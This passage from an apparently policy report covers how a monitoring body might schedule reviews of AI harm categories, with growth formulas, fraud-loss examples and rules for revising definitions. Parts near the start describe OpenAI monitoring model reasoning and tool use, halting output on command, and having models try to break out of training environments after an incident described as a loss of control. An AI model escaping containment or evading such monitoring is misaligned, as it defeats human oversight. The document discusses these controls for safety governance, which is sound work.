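The monitoring samples every token, or fragment of text, a model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* explains that software flags suspicious activity and passes it to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use.

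The September guidelines concern safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make these documents as rigorous as those for aircraft. It was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

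By 18 November, OpenAI had taken further precautions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment to test whether it can contain them.

Most of these changes affect how OpenAI contains and monitors its models rather than which dangers it lists. Making these changes first is sensible in an emergency. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, while the rewrite announced in August was still unfinished in late September. A monitoring body should likewise be free to warn a bank about a harm, or ask a developer for data on it, before deciding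 whether to list the harm.

Someone also has to be responsible for revising the list. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company's Head of Preparedness is among those who may propose updates. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is correct, an organization whose review depends on one team should say in advance who takes over if that team closes.

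### What should start a review

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that developers commonly state in their safety policies how often they will test their models and how they will update the policies. A review can begin on a fixed date, after an event such as a breach, or when a model passes a set level in a test.

Of the ways to trigger a revision, only a fixed review date works when nothing dramatic has happened. It makes the monitoring body look at categories that nobody complains about, including long-standing conditions and entries that are no longer useful. It also gives banks and other data suppliers time to prepare. However, a harm that appears the week after a review must wait almost a full cycle to be considered.

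Reviewing the list after an incident can reveal what tests and experts missed, as happened with the Hugging Face breach. But such reviews come after the damage, and they favour widely reported harms. A body that reopened its list after every widely reported deepfake would spend its time on deepfakes. It could limit this by agreeing beforehand which events justify a review, such as a confirmed harm that no current category covers, or a loss ten times larger than any earlier one in its category.

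A capability trigger can act before anyone is hurt, which makes it the best choice for biological attack. It depends on a good measure, which is hard to find, as OpenAI's latest proposal shows. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a plan that would require developers to prove they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to exceed an agreed level. OpenAI suggests basing the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests.

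Perplexity is easy to calculate, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so nobody else can check them. A body that relied on perplexity alone might see no change while a model became much better at planning an attack. OpenAI noted in 2025 that it could sometimes improve its models without a major new training run, so counting training runs would also miss some improvements.

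Other developers' decisions can also prompt a review. OpenAI's 2025 update allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A public monitoring body would have reason to watch the danger more closely after such a release.

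OpenAI's framework for regulators combines all of these approaches. The company reviews the whole framework at least once a year, considering changes in the law, capabilities and safeguards, and incidents elsewhere in the industry. Every six months, it decides whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It may also run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to think the risk has changed.

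One questionable exception to the six-monthly check is that OpenAI does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Releases can be delayed, and OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. If a company skipped a check and then postponed the release, the old report would go without an update for longer than intended. The exception would be safer if it expired on the planned release date.

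### How much can change between reviews

If a measure of capability doubles every D months and a body reviews its list every T months, the measure grows between reviews by a factor of

growth = 2^(T/D)

Suppose capability is measured by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half its attempts, and that this length doubles every four months. That is three doublings a year, so if a model can do one-hour tasks at one annual review, its successor will be able to do eight-hour tasks at the next.

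| Time between reviews | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 10.8 times | 4 times |

To keep growth below a chosen factor G, the body can turn the formula around:

T = D × log₂(G)

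If a monitoring body wants a capability measure to no more than double between reviews, it must hold them at least as often as the measure doubles. If it will accept only 50% growth, and the measure doubles every four months, it needs a review about every ten weeks. Few bodies could question a large panel that often, so they would have to rely on a small standing group or an automatic trigger.

A new entry also takes time to produce data. If staff need six months to write a case definition and arrange a supply of reports, up to 18 months can pass between an annual review and the first figures, and the measure can grow 23-fold in that time. Quarterly reviews would cut the maximum delay to nine months and the growth to 4.8-fold. Six of those nine months are preparation, so the body would then gain more from drafting definitions for likely categories in advance than from reviewing the list even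 more often.

The doubling time is uncertain. Suppose a body reviews its list every seven months because it believes capability doubles in that time. If the true doubling time were four months, capability would grow by a factor of 3.4 between reviews. Recalculating the doubling time at each review is easy, but a few new models can shift the estimate a lot, so it is better to plan for the shorter end of the plausible range.

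OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months. A body that met every January would have learned of both ratings in January 2027, four months after the release of Astra. If it had also met every July, it would have discussed the High rating in July 2026 but not the Critical rating until January 2027.

A capability trigger avoids the wait if it goes off early enough. Suppose tests detect only half of a model's true ability, the body needs two months to respond, and ability doubles every four months. By the time the body responds, the model's true ability will be 2 × 2^(2/4), or about 2.8, times the test result that activated the trigger. The body should therefore set the trigger at about 35% of the level it considers dangerous.

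### Why eight times the capability is not eight times the harm

The formula describes what models can do in tests, and a monitoring body that multiplied expected harm by the same factor as test performance would badly misjudge its priorities. Annual losses from cloned-voice fraud equal the number of calls, times the share that succeed, times the average loss per success. Suppose criminals make one million calls, 2% succeed and each success costs the victim $9,000, for a total of $180 million. A year later, the software scores eight times as high on a test of voice quality. Criminals make 1.5 million calls, and 3% would succeed, but banks now stop 40% of the resulting payments. Losses rise by 35%, to $243 million.

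Capability grew much faster than losses because most of the work in a fraud happens outside the software. Criminals still have to find victims, hold their attention and move the money. Once a cloned voice is good enough to fool a worried parent, further improvements add little. The same technology also helps banks detect fraud. OpenAI makes a similar argument about cyberattacks. It thinks defenders have a brief advantage because they can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally powerful tools.

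Harm can also grow faster than capability. Suppose an attack requires five steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance for one step to 90%, the overall chance rises only to 5.6%. If it does so for all five, the overall chance rises to 59%. A body that saw little effect from the first improvement might wrongly conclude that the danger is under control. But if the fifth step requires a material that only one novice in 100 can obtain, the overall chance cannot exceed 1%, however much the model helps with the other four.

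Growth in AI capability is a good reason to review a harm category, but the monitoring body cannot work out from that growth alone how to change its estimate of harm. It also needs to know which steps in an attack still stop attackers. Specialists in fraud, disease or computer security can often answer this better than the people who test the models.

### Changing a definition without losing the trend

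Frequent revision makes it harder to tell whether a harm is growing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, California's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state's own reporting law, SB 53, defines the term more narrowly and excludes the breach. A database that switched between these definitions would record a sharp rise or fall in incidents even if AI systems behaved the same as before.

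Staff should number each version of a case definition and store the version with every record. They should also record the facts of a case, including who did what to whom and with which tool, separately from its category, so that an analyst can reclassify it in minutes. If an old entry contains only the label "persuasion", nobody can work out later whether it would count as harmful manipulation.

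Suppose a monitoring body records 20,000 complaints of cloned-voice fraud in a year, counting any complaint that mentions a fake voice. The next year it also requires that the real speaker denied making the call, and the total is 16,800. The 16% drop may be due to the stricter definition rather than to a fall in fraud.

To check, staff draw 400 of the old complaints at random and apply the new definition. Of these, 280, or 70%, still qualify. The earlier total under the new definition would therefore have been about 14,000, so the fraud has risen by 20%. The true share probably lies between 65.5% and 74.5%, which puts the rise between 13% and 28%. At ten minutes a record, the check takes about 67 hours, while rereading all the old complaints would take more than 3,300.

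Old records do not always contain the facts needed to apply a new definition. If they do not show whether the person being impersonated denied making the call, for example, the monitoring body needs an overlap period in which it counts new cases under both the old and new definitions. Six months is usually enough for a common fraud. Analysts can then use the ratio between the two counts to adjust the old figures for the years near the change. They should be more cautious about earlier years, because the ratio may drift as criminals change their methods.

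In 2025, OpenAI simplified its risk levels to High and Critical, but its framework for regulators uses three tiers for cyberattacks, the highest of which closely resembles Critical. A table of equivalents would help readers follow one danger across these scales. When a capability test becomes too easy to distinguish between models, the monitoring body should run at least two older models on the replacement test. If it tests only the newest model, it cannot tell whether a change in scores comes from the model or the test.

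OpenAI promises to publish a log of material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days of an update. A monitoring body could keep a similar log and add the estimated effect of each change on its figures. For the fraud example, the entry would be a single line stating that the new definition reduces the count by about 30%.

### Temporary places and rules for leaving

A body can respond quickly without rebuilding its whole list if it reserves some capacity for temporary entries. A body with six analysts, for example, might assign one to a new category for six months. As with interim disease listings, the entry should expire unless the body votes to keep it. The body should allow only one renewal, because repeated renewals would make the entry permanent without anyone comparing it with the other categories.

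Permanent entries need rules for removal. The body could remove cloned-voice fraud, for example, if there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases in each of four consecutive quarters and it judged that the fraud would not return once monitoring stopped. The threshold for adding the fraud to the list should be higher, perhaps 200 cases in a quarter. If both thresholds were 150, the body would repeatedly add and remove a fraud that varied between 140 and 160 cases, paying to restart monitoring each time.

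The body should not use case counts to decide whether to drop biological attack from the list, since everyone hopes for years without an attack. It could drop the category if a better-equipped institute took over the tests and agreed to share the results. It should keep setting aside time for open-ended searching, the AI equivalent of a place for Disease X, regardless of results, because a year without discoveries does not show that there is nothing to find.

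When a monitoring body removes a category from its list, it should keep measuring that harm on a small scale. Testing each major new model once, or sampling complaints once a year, would show whether the removal had been a mistake. OpenAI listed manipulation about 13 months after it removed persuasion. A body that stopped measuring for that long could not tell afterwards when a change had begun.

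Switching categories also takes working time. Suppose an analyst averts $12 million of harm a year by monitoring one category and could avert $15 million by monitoring another, but would need three months to set up the new work. The analyst would avert $3 million less harm during those three months and $250,000 more in each month afterward, so the switch would break even 15 months after it began. If priorities changed again before then, keeping the old list would have averted more harm.

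Fast-moving conditions are therefore a reason to review the list often but switch categories only when the gap is large. If the new category would avert $30 million a year, the switch would pay for itself in five months. Changing the rating of an existing category has almost no set-up cost, as OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity shows, so the body can do that as soon as the evidence supports it. It can leave most decisions about adding and removing categories to the yearly review.
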